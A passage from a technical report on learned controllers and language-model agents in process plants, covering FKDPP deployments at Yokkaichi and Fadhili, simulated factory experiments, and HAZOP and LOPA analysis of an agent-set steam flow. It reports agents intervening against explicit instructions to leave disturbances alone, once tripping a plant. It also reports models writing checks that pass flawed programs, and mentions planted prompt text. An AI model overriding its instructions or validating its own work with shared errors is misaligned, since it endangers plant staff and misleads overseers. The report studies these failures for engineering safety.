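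| | PID | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers supply | Target and three tuning numbers | Process model, cost function, limits | Simulator or plant data, reward |
| Work during operation | Trivial | Solves an optimisation at each step | Small |
| What engineers can prove | Stability margins, given a rough model | Stability and respect for limits, given an accurate model | Usually little about the policy itself; they rely on tests |
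| Best suited to | One variable with a steady target | Several interacting variables that engineers can model well | Processes that still need frequent manual adjustment |

A filter can keep the learned controller's commands within limits, but those commands can still be bad. Engineers can also combine learning with model predictive control (MPC). *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) adds a learned estimate of long-term value to MPC and tests the result on a simulated chemical reactor.

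The cost of learning is mostly engineering time. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), says a typical deployment takes one to two years and that the technology complements PID and advanced process control. The hypothetical column agent would earn €61,320 a year before allowing for accidents. If MPC could capture most of that, a one- to two-year project would be hard to justify. Learning makes more sense where engineers have seriously tried conventional control and operators still adjust the valves by hand.

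### How Yokogawa's algorithm updates a policy

Yokogawa and NAIST developed their algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The name describes it fairly well if read backwards.

Dynamic policy programming is the method of learning. Many algorithms switch to whatever action currently looks best. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) instead subtracts a penalty for moving away from the existing policy, then makes the new policy the starting point for the next round. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), which uses the same method to teach a robot to handle cloth, gives the quantity to maximise. In words, it is the expected total reward minus 1/η times the difference between the two policies. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set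 of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ π′(a | s) × log[π′(a | s) / π(a | s)], summed over all actions a

The policy that maximises this quantity is:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) × exp[η × Q(s, a)] / Z(s)

Here s is the current state and a is a possible action. π(a | s) is the probability that the old policy gives to that action in that state, and π′(a | s) is the new probability. The positive number η (eta) sets how far one update can move the policy. Z(s) is the sum of the top line over all actions, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and continuing well afterwards:

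Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)], summed over all next states s′

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′, r(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the highest total reward obtainable from s′ onwards, after subtracting the penalties for changing the policy. T is unknown, so the software estimates these values from its trials.

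Suppose the column's controller can lower, hold or raise the steam, and starts with a probability of one third for each. In early trials, lowering it appears to be worth €10 more than holding, and raising it €10 less. With η at 0.01, one update moves the probabilities to 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%. The controller would still try all three actions, so it could correct itself if the estimates came from a few lucky trials. An algorithm that always took the action with the best estimate would choose "lower" every time, and could use its next trials on a bad policy. If the estimates stayed the same, 20 updates would raise the probability of "lower" to about 87%. Each update multiplies the current probabilities, so the policy reflects the sum of many estimates, and random errors partly cancel out.

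Small updates make better use of scarce trials, but the resulting controller can still take extreme actions. The policy on the water rig, which came from the same family of algorithms, learned to open its valve all the way.

The kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are, lets the method handle many measurements. The software uses it to estimate the value of a new state from similar states it has already encountered. Without a kernel or a similar function, the software would need separate experience of every combination of temperatures and flows.

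A factorial policy makes it easier to control many valves by splitting up the choice of moves. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have 9,765,625. In the simplest version, each valve has its own five probabilities, so ten valves need only 50 numbers in each state. The choice for each valve still depends on the same measurements, but the policy may miss a good pair of moves if neither looks good alone.

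NAIST and Yokogawa first tested the approach in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) used a variant with a faster kernel calculation. It learned a stable policy and performed about as well as a leading model-based controller. This is a good result for a method that wasn't given the plant's equations, but it is no reason to replace a model-based controller that already works.

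### Results from working plants

Google's data centres are the best-known early case. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, with people acting on its recommendations. By 2018, Google was letting the software control cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the best one that met its safety constraints. Google put the average saving at around 30%. The system was closer to MPC with a learned model than to a controller trained by trial and error. Unlike many plants, a data centre also makes no physical product that a bad control decision could spoil.

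The Japanese case is closer to the invented column. At Yokkaichi, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. JSR owned the plant when the project began in August 2020, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, a balance that rain or snow could upset. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says the team chose this column because they did not want to replace PID or advanced control where those methods worked.

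The engineers trained FKDPP on a simulator of the plant, then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods with problems. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The software then began moving the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active. Operators could switch it off at any time.

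In the first field test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller worked for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

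The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of operation. The controller had held the level steady through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and cut steam use by 40%. Staff say it keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like it to stay within 2%.

The 40% figure comes from the companies. The baseline is the steam the plant previously used to control the liquid level manually, so the figure applies to level control in one column and not to the plant's total steam. Yokogawa gives neither the tonnage nor the dates of the baseline period, so it is impossible to tell how much weather or production contributed. The figure also does not show that learning beats MPC, because nobody has published a trial of the two side by side, though staff say they tried advanced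 control on these valves without success. Staff also say the AI can move both valves at once while a person cannot, but any automatic controller that coordinated the valves could do the same.

The controller's years of operation are the more persuasive evidence. Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026).

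The second large deployment is at Fadhili, a gas plant run by the Saudi oil company Aramco. One unit there removes acidic gases from natural gas by washing it with a liquid called amine, then uses steam to drive the gases out of the amine so it can be reused. In October 2025, Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reported that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling the unit.

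Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled its core process. They trained on a simulator, and engineers evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's CENTUM VP control system. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the existing safety and interlock functions stayed intact.

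The companies report 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions, but they gave no baseline for these figures. According to Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone*, they described the results as initial while a detailed evaluation continued. That December, Gopalakrishnan explained how the agents complement each other but gave no new measurements. The Fadhili project shows that several learned controllers can run parts of one unit together, but the size of the savings remains provisional.

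### How a trained controller fails

A simulator is never exactly right, and optimisation makes small errors expensive. If the column's controller can choose any flow, it will learn from the simulator to use about 9.7 tonnes of steam instead of 10, which saves €4.50 and leaves the impurity at 0.985%, just inside the limit. If the real column leaves only 5% more impurity than the simulated one, the product contains 1.03% impurity and the plant loses €500. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* that controllers trained on simulators can easily suffer from this kind of mismatch.

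Engineers can vary the simulator during training so that the policy has to work across a range of plausible columns. To tolerate impurity 10% higher than expected, the controller would need a little over 9.8 tonnes of steam, which gives up about 40% of the saving. Live measurements also help if the policy has learned to add steam when measured impurity is high. Gopalakrishnan says FKDPP doesn't depend too much on an accurate simulator, but the six months of human review at Yokkaichi suggest that the engineers there still wanted to compare the simulator with the real column.

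Unfamiliar states are harder to deal with, because a policy returns an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. Suppose the column's analyser sticks at 0.5%. That reading indicates product purer than necessary, so the controller reduces the steam. The reading doesn't change, so the controller keeps reducing the steam until it reaches 8 tonnes. Each move would be reasonable if the reading were true. An operator might notice that the number had not moved for hours, but the controller won't unless its training included stuck analysers and its state includes enough history to reveal one. Yokogawa describes its AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent", and four good years at Yokkaichi don't show what the limit is. They are good evidence that it can handle the weather and feed changes that occurred, but only weak evidence about instrument failures that may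 not have.

Equipment also ages. As deposits build up on the column's trays, the same amount of steam separates the mixture less well, but a frozen policy keeps applying the old relationship between steam and separation. MPC has this problem too, but engineers can refit its model and inspect what changed. With a learned controller, they have to update the simulator, retrain the policy and repeat the tests when monitoring detects drift.

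The Yokkaichi record is unclear on how well a policy keeps working as the plant changes. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same AI model stayed in use after modifications during a shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. In a later customer account, it said that a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different changes, but until Yokogawa explains them, a plant should plan to retest the controller after every major overhaul. As a safeguard, the staff at Yokkaichi can go back to the existing model if a new version doesn't work.

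## Language-model agents that operate machines

Unlike a learned controller, a language model can read an order, an alarm message or a technician's note, and it can start work without any training on the plant. Engineers describe the plant to it in text and give it functions to call. The drawbacks are that each decision takes seconds and that the model may give a different answer to the same input.

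### One order through the loop

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) built a simulated factory based on a real demonstration line. A hexagonal conveyor belt connects six modules. One dispenses plates, two insert wooden blocks into them, one inspects the result, one removes faulty blocks and one hands the finished product to a delivery vehicle.

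Suppose a customer orders a plate with five identical blocks, and a single agent runs the whole factory. Software around the model writes a prompt containing the factory's layout, the usual workflow, the order and the current state (an empty plate is on the belt beside the first assembly module). The prompt comes with a list of the functions physically possible at that moment. For example, the model can load the plate into the module but can't insert a block until the plate is inside. Everything in the prompt can influence the model's choice, including any text an attacker has planted there.

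The model replies with structured text that names a function and its settings, in this case the function that loads the plate. A tool server, a small program that stores the machine's network address, translates the reply into a machine command and sends it. The machine reports that the plate is loaded. The software adds this result and the new state to the next prompt, and the model replies again. The loop ends when the model answers in ordinary text instead of calling a function. This order takes at least 18 function calls. Five insert blocks, three dispense, inspect and deliver the plate, and the other ten move, load or unload it.

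The factory uses three communication standards. The tool servers receive the model's calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing functions to a language model and passing on its calls. They run the machines' functions over OPC UA, an industrial standard through which machines make their data and functions available to other software. MQTT carries state updates and messages between agents. It is a messaging standard in which programs publish messages on named topics and a central broker forwards them to every subscribed program. If engineers replace a module, they have to update its tool server but don't have to change the software that runs the loop.

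The hypothetical column agent could use the same loop. It would call a function to set the steam flow, and its prompt might include the operators' notes from the last shift.

### One agent or several

Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work. In the monolithic arrangement, a single agent controls every module. In the peer-to-peer arrangement, each of the six modules has its own agent, which also controls the belt on its side of the hexagon and messages other agents directly. In the orchestrator arrangement, a central agent runs the belt and delegates everything else to six module agents.

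All the agents used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Each arrangement attempted nine challenges ten times each. An attempt counted as a success if the agents fulfilled the order.

| Challenge | Single agent | Peer-to-peer | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary orders, two of which need a refill or rework | 100% | 100% | 100% |
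| Two orders at once | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| First assembly module holds only defective blocks | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| First assembly module reports success but inserts nothing | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Conveyor reports success but the plate doesn't move | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean solve rate over the nine challenges | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| Mean time | 163 seconds | 353 seconds | 279 seconds |

The orchestrator looks slightly worse on average, but the gap is only six runs out of 90 and depends on the mix of challenges. It would come out ahead in a factory whose belts failed more often than its blocks. All three arrangements were reliable on ordinary orders, and almost all the differences come from the last three challenges, in which the agents get no information about what has gone wrong.

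The single agent was fastest because it didn't have to exchange messages. The peer-to-peer agents were slow partly because they competed for the same graphics processor. The orchestrator's mean time includes 1,050 seconds for the challenge with defective blocks. Without that challenge, the mean is 182 seconds.

### Faults that no machine reports

In a silent fault, a machine reports success although nothing has happened. When the conveyor fails in this way, the agent tells it to move the plate clockwise and receives a success message, but the next state update shows that the plate has not moved. The order can succeed only if the agent stops relying on the message and sends the plate counterclockwise.

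The orchestrator's central agent did this in all ten runs. It could see the whole belt and had little to do besides routing and coordination. The single agent could also see the whole belt, but it was handling assembly, inspection and delivery too, all in one growing record of events. In six of ten runs, it kept retrying until it ran out of time or calls. The peer-to-peer agents each controlled only part of the belt, so they had to pass information about the fault to one another, and none of them could plan a new route for the whole factory.

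The defective blocks had the opposite effect. Inspection kept rejecting the product, which could be fixed by using the second assembly module, where there were good blocks of the same types. The single agent worked this out every time. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning, "maybe I should try the other assembly module". The orchestrator's central agent usually sent the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until it timed out, using about two million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Its instructions specified which module handled each type of block, and this may have discouraged it from trying the other one.

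Unlike a fixed production sequence, these agents could diagnose faults for which nobody had written a response. But they had a lot of help from the factory's equipment, which included an inspection module that exposed bad assemblies, a spare assembly module, and a second route around the belt. In a plant without spare equipment, an agent might find a fault but be unable to work around it.

The simulation also gave the agents a reliable way to catch a false report. It sent a state update only when something had changed, so the prompt always showed the plate's true position. A real factory would need separate sensors for this, such as a light beam at each stop. If the software updated the plate's position whenever the conveyor reported success, a false report would put the wrong position in the prompt, and the agent might try to load a plate that wasn't there.

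Köhle and colleagues tested the updates by removing them from the single agent's prompts. The agent's mean solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. Without the updates, the agent had to work out the factory's state from its own past actions, and couldn't tell whether a machine was broken or it had got the state wrong.

The same problem could affect the hypothetical column. The distributed control system (DCS) may confirm a new setpoint of 9.5 tonnes an hour even though the steam valve is stuck, because the confirmation means only that the DCS has accepted the number. The software should also check the flow meter a few minutes later and the product's purity after that, and put the confirmation and both readings in the next prompt.

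The experiment ran each challenge only ten times, so a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The factory had only six modules around one belt, and the simulation left out sensor noise and network delays. Köhle and colleagues tested only one model, and a stronger one might have escaped the orchestrator's loop. The results are good evidence that the division of work affects which faults agents can solve, but weak evidence about which arrangement a particular plant should choose.

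### What the model needs to be told

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, software summarises the measurements for the model. The first version gave the target and measured values for the product's composition, but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 left the composition 13.6 percentage points off target in all three runs. After Alhazmi added the difference, the same model reduced the error to 0.2 points in all three.

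Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, studied what an agent should know about a real plant. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs their test plant in South Korea, which supplies the very dry air that some factories need. They wrote a description of about 45,000 characters covering each sensor's known faults, the links between machines and the lessons of past incidents. They then gave nine tasks from the plant's records, such as explaining an unusual oscillation, to agents built on four open-weight models with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters.

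The agents avoided the most tempting mistake in each task about 20 percentage points more often when the prompt included the description. The smallest model's overall score improved as much as the largest one's. The agents also used lessons from past incidents when these were in the prompt, but seldom looked for them when they were only in the operating journal. One lesson, from a real machine, was that a status flag can indicate normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally.

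Somebody has to write this description and keep it up to date. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists that work and the model's response time among the constraints on using such agents. For the hypothetical column, the description might mention that the analyser sometimes sticks, that rain cools the upper trays, and that a rising pressure reading usually means a fouled condenser. Experienced operators know such things but may never have written them down.

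### Tests on physical equipment

Xia's dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, includes one of the earliest tests on a real production line. In 2023, agents based on an early OpenAI model received 50 tasks in everyday language and planned the steps for each. The line could carry out the plan and complete the task in 88% of cases.

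A later experiment by Xia tested single decisions. Each model read a series of events from the line and chose a command, which Xia compared with the correct one. GPT-4o was right in 81 of 100 cases. It made no mistakes in routine operation but was right in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors (13 of 32, calculated from the percentages). Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, did better on the exceptions (69%) but worse on routine work (63%), so good performance in routine operation is a poor guide to how an agent will handle exceptions.

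In one wrong answer, the model responded to a conveyor failure by running the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam. The correct command was to alert a supervisor. The human raters gave the model's reasoning three points out of five. A technician might also try reversing the conveyor, but could first check whether anybody had a hand in the machine.

Xia then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of events paired with correct commands. GPT-4o rose to 100% on both kinds of case, and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, went from 37% to 96% overall. Xia cautions that this result depends on the examples representing what the system will encounter. Fine-tuning can therefore prepare a model for exceptions that somebody has thought of, but it gives little assurance that the model will handle others. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its 41% is probably a poor guide to what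 current models would score.

The best recent evidence from industrial equipment comes from Joo and Kim. In live runs on the air-drying plant, their agents changed setpoints through fixed software that blocked any command outside set limits, and they brought the controlled value into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. This is encouraging, but with so few runs the true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

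In *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, Liu, Xu and Polzer (2026) used MCP and OPC UA to connect GPT-5.1 to a physical cell with two robots and two conveyors. The agents found the machines' data themselves and built a digital replica of the cell in about two hours, compared with several weeks by hand. They can also send commands back, for example to change a robot's feed rate. Liu and colleagues measured the set-up time and how well the camera recognised equipment, but not how often the commands were correct.

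Tests of the newest models on physical machines are rarer still. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each controlled a robot arm in a buzz-wire game, where the player guides a loop along a bent wire without touching it. In eight attempts each, both models improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra got 60% of the way along the wire on its first attempt and completed it on the last two. Over the final four attempts, GPT-6 Astra averaged 93.8% of the wire and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 62.5%. The game is much simpler than operating a production line.

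### Agents against conventional control

Alhazmi tested agents and conventional control on the same disturbances in the simulated chemical plant. Four versions of the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each ran 13 scenarios three times. The plant tripped (shut down automatically at a hard limit) in 3 of the 156 agent runs, compared with 15 of 39 runs with basic controllers alone.

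However, with the full set of conventional controls, the plant never tripped and produced between 6% and 14% more than it did under the agents. A simple script with nine rules for responding to alarms also avoided every trip. The agents were much better at finding causes, and their final diagnosis was right in 60% of runs, against 8% for the script.

The agents intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the basic controllers could cope and the right decision was to do nothing. Their instructions told them to leave such disturbances alone, and software gave them an exact forecast of what would happen if they did. Most of these interventions did no serious harm, but in one run GLM-5.2 made five changes, each acceptable by itself, that together drained a vessel and tripped the plant. An agent would be safer if it acted only with good reason, rather than looking for something to do at every cycle.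 Engineers would have to enforce this with software, since the instructions weren't enough.

Rosenthal's experiment on a simulated distillation column suggests which jobs suit an agent. The agent's accumulated error was at most about 36% of that of a linear model predictive controller (MPC) when the column had to reach new purity targets away from its usual operating conditions. However, its error was about ten times larger than the MPC's when the column had to hold its targets against disturbances. The hypothetical column agent would spend most of its time holding targets, which is a strong argument for using MPC for that job.

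The case for agents is stronger when equipment breaks and somebody has to choose a response. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and a distillation column with faults such as failed pumps and lost cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 scenarios. With agents based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, and some method of checking their actions, it stopped in only five to eight. In four scenarios, no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have prevented a stop, so five stops may be close to the best possible result. But in the runs without an agent, nobody responded to the fault. A real plant has operators, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents would do better than those operators.

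The same experiment shows a risk in using several agents to check each other. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked the model's choices, in 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed each choice, and in 7 with fixed rules. A reviewer based on the same model is likely to miss the same errors, so it does not provide an independent check.

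### Having the model write a program instead

Köhle and colleagues also propose using their agents without involving the model in live operation. The model receives an order and works out the sequence of function calls in a simulation, which confirms that the sequence produces the right product. An engineer then reviews and approves the resulting program, and the plant's conventional control system runs it.

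A function call takes effect as soon as the model makes it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a program can outlast the run that produced it, so people can inspect it, rerun it, compare it with an earlier version and repair the part that failed. For an order of 500 identical plates with 18 steps each, an agent choosing each step at run time would make at least 9,000 choices, any of which could go wrong. An engineer could instead review the 18 steps once and let the control system repeat them.

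| | Agent chooses each step | Model writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 4 seconds per call in the simplest simulated orders | Usually milliseconds to choose the next step, after a delay for simulation and review |
| Repeatability | The single agent needed between 18 and 24 calls for the same order | Same steps under the same conditions, including any mistakes |
| Unforeseen faults | Sometimes finds a way round | Stops, or carries on wrongly if it has no check for the fault |
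| Review | After the event, unless a person approves each step | Before the program runs |

A run-time agent can produce repeatable results. With randomness set low, one of Rosenthal's models produced practically identical results in ten runs on an undisturbed column. But those conditions were easy, and predictable behaviour matters most in a plant when conditions are difficult.

Generated programs also fail often. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write PLC programs for 100 simulated tasks, then ran each program under several conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In 65% of the hard cases that involved positioning machinery, its programs broke a safety rule, for example by moving something at a forbidden time. The models had one attempt and could not test and correct their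 work, so the process that Köhle and colleagues propose should do better.

In one typical mistake, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The program works whenever the gripper is quick enough, so a single successful simulation wouldn't reveal the problem. To catch it, a simulation has to vary the machines' response times. The program can avoid the problem by waiting until a sensor confirms the grip.

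Automatic checks can contain the same mistakes as the program they test. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrote both a program for handing a workpiece to a receiver and the conditions the program had to meet. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, which was impossible, so the program passed its checks but could never finish the job. An engineer who knows the machine might notice this at once, but is less likely to after reviewing many other programs that day.

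Models can also write conventional controllers. *ControlHarbor* (2026) gives several Claude models an hour to design a controller for each of 44 tasks on 13 simulated plants. In 44 of the sessions, all on the easier plants, a model had a passing controller within ten minutes. In 14 others, the controller ran its own simulation of the plant during the test, which took so long that the test timed out. A model could help engineers set up an MPC for the hypothetical column in the same way, and the MPC would then choose the steam flow without using a language model.

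The remaining argument for a run-time agent is that it can respond to problems nobody foresaw. With the conveyor blocked, a prewritten program would send the plate clockwise, receive a success message and try to load a plate that hadn't arrived. A sensor check after each move would catch the fault, but the program would have to stop unless somebody had also written an alternative route.

A plant can combine the two approaches. The program handles normal production and stops when a sensor reading doesn't match a machine's reported status. An agent then looks for the cause and proposes a new sequence, which must be simulated and approved by an engineer before the line restarts. The orchestrator took about four and a half minutes on average to complete the order with the blocked conveyor, so a few more minutes for approval would usually be acceptable on a line that can safely stand still. A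 process that deteriorates while it waits needs a prepared response that doesn't depend on a language model.

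## Analysing what can go wrong when the agent acts

Process plants study their hazards before they start up or make an important change. These studies usually treat the operator as both a possible cause of an accident, by entering a wrong setpoint, and a safeguard, by responding to an alarm. Both roles change when an agent takes over the decision. CISA and its partners warn that adding AI to OT "inevitably generates new failure states", and tell plants to include these in their safety procedures. For the hypothetical column, the accident to prevent is a release of flammable vapour caused by excessive pressure.

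### Studying one command

Most plants begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators takes one part of the plant at a time, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to find ways it could go wrong. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and the safeguards against it. The method began in chemical plants, but it also works for control signals. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), for example, applies it to the controls of a dam's spillway gates.

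The column agent has one command, which sets the steam flow. A HAZOP of that command might look like this:

| Deviation | How it could happen | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much steam | The agent orders 12 tonnes an hour while deposits are clogging the condenser | Vapour arrives faster than the condenser can liquefy it, and pressure rises | Alarm, SIS, relief valve |
| Too little steam | The agent orders 8 tonnes during a heavy feed | Spoiled product, and possibly trouble in the next unit | Analyser, laboratory test |
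| Too early | The agent raises the steam at start-up before cooling water is flowing | Pressure rises | Start-up interlock, SIS, relief valve |
| Too late | The condenser loses cooling just after the agent's half-hourly decision | Pressure rises before the agent acts again | Alarm, SIS, relief valve |
| Repeated | A confirmation goes missing, so the agent sends "add 0.5 tonnes" four times | Steam rises by 2 tonnes instead of 0.5 | Upper limit on the setpoint |
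| Sent to the wrong unit | The agent uses the tag of a neighbouring column | One column overheats and the other doesn't respond | The neighbour's own limits, alarms and SIS |

The first row shows that a command can be dangerous even inside the operating envelope. Twelve tonnes an hour is safe when the condenser is clean but may not be when it is clogged. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise note that in their simulated plant, limits on setpoints don't guarantee that the process will stay within safe limits afterwards.

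Their simulation also shows that there may be little time to intervene. With no intervention, the plant shut itself down about 13 minutes after the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and 7 minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column. An agent that decides every half hour could easily miss both events, so operators can't rely on it to correct them.

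A simple change could reduce the risk in the "repeated" row. If the agent sends "set the steam to 10.5 tonnes" instead of "add 0.5 tonnes", sending the command four times has the same effect as sending it once.

The team has to repeat this exercise for normal operation, start-up, shutdown, maintenance, upsets and emergency shutdown. Six deviations in six conditions make 36 cases for one command. An agent with thirty functions could have up to 1,080 cases, not counting the different orders in which it might call those functions.

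### Causes that come with the agent

A flow controller usually raises a fault when a measurement is missing, but a language model may make up a value and carry on. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked four fairly small open-weight models whether to allow commands to industrial machines, sometimes without telling them the machine's current state. Some replies noted that values were missing and then assumed values for them. On the column, an agent whose analyser was offline might assume an impurity of 0.5% and cut the steam.

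The same experiment shows why a HAZOP should list the information behind each decision. The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a light curtain, a beam that detects people near the machine, is clear, but not when somebody is blocking the beam. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 such pairs, in which the same command required opposite answers. Without the machine's state, none of the four models got more than one pair right, even when it had the safety rules. With the state, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The test was small and newer models might do better, but no model can reliably tell two situations apart if it receives the same text for both. For the column, the team should therefore check that the agent receives the condenser's condition as well as the purity and the steam flow.

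Endless retries can turn a minor fault into a dangerous one. Suppose the steam valve sticks at 10 tonnes an hour. The agent requests 10.5, detects no change, and gradually raises its request to 12. When the valve comes free, the flow jumps to 12 tonnes an hour instead of the intended 10.5. Conventional controllers have a similar problem, called integral wind-up, in which the correction keeps growing while the valve cannot respond. Engineers program these controllers to stop accumulating the error, and an agent needs an equivalent limit on retries.

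Two agents can also create a hazard together. Suppose a second agent manages cooling water for the whole site and reduces the flow to the column to save pumping costs, while the column agent adds steam to improve purity. The combination raises the pressure, even though each agent stays within its own envelope and a separate HAZOP of each might find nothing wrong.

Finally, an agent can act sensibly on a false measurement. Conventional controllers do this too, but an agent may use the same false reading in several decisions and give the operator a convincing explanation for each. The effects can appear far from the faulty sensor. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a pressure sensor on the reactor read 1.2 bar too low. Without intervention, the plant shut down about three hours later because of a high liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column, in a different unit.

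### From a list of hazards to a number

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often one of these sequences would end in an accident. It multiplies the frequency of the cause by the failure probability of each independent safeguard.

The following calculation for the column under an operator uses invented figures. The steam control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator misses the pressure alarm or responds too late one time in ten. The relief valve, a mechanical valve that opens by itself at high pressure, fails one time in 100.

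0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

The company tolerates at most 0.000005 such accidents a year, or one in 200,000 years. The SIS therefore needs a safety function that cuts off the steam, and this function may fail on at most:

0.000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.05, or 5% of demands

IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003), the process industry's main standard for safety instrumented systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails on 1% to 10% of demands, the occasions when the plant needs it to work. The range is 0.1% to 1% for SIL 2, 0.01% to 0.1% for SIL 3, and 0.001% to 0.01% for SIL 4. The column needs a SIL 1 function.

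Now suppose the agent sets the steam and causes 0.3 demands a year, and the operator earns no credit as a safeguard:

0.3 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.003 accidents a year

0.000005 ÷ 0.003 = 0.0017, or about 0.17% of demands

The same safety function now has to meet SIL 2. If the plant kept the old version, with its 5% failure probability, it could expect 0.00015 accidents a year, 30 times its limit.

The cause became more frequent because the agent can send a command that is wrong for the conditions even when every instrument and valve works. A rate of 0.3 dangerous commands a year means one in 58,400 decisions. The steam control can also still fail by itself, and adding its 0.1 failures a year would tighten the requirement to 0.125%, which is still SIL 2.

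The operator lost the credit for two reasons. In this plant, the alarm uses the same pressure transmitter as the agent, so a false reading could both mislead the agent and keep the alarm from sounding. The operator also no longer adjusts the column every half hour, and nobody has shown that someone who isn't regularly adjusting it would respond in time. The relief valve keeps its credit because it shares nothing with the agent, but engineers have to confirm that it is large enough for the highest steam flow the agent can order.

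A SIL 2 rating isn't enough by itself, because a function that fails on 0.8% of demands is SIL 2 but would leave the column with nearly five times the tolerable number of accidents. Reaching 0.17% may also require new equipment. If a single chain of sensor, logic and valve develops a hidden fault λ times a year and is tested every T years, it is out of action for about λ × T ÷ 2 of the time. With λ at 0.05 and a test every two years, that gives the original 5%. Reaching 0.17% would mean testing it every 24 days, so the plant would probably fit a second sensor and valve instead.

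Better evidence or better design could justify a gentler requirement:

| Case | Calculation | Accidents a year without the safety function | It may fail on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sets the steam | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5% | SIL 1 |
| Agent, no credit for the alarm | 0.3 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.17% | SIL 2 |
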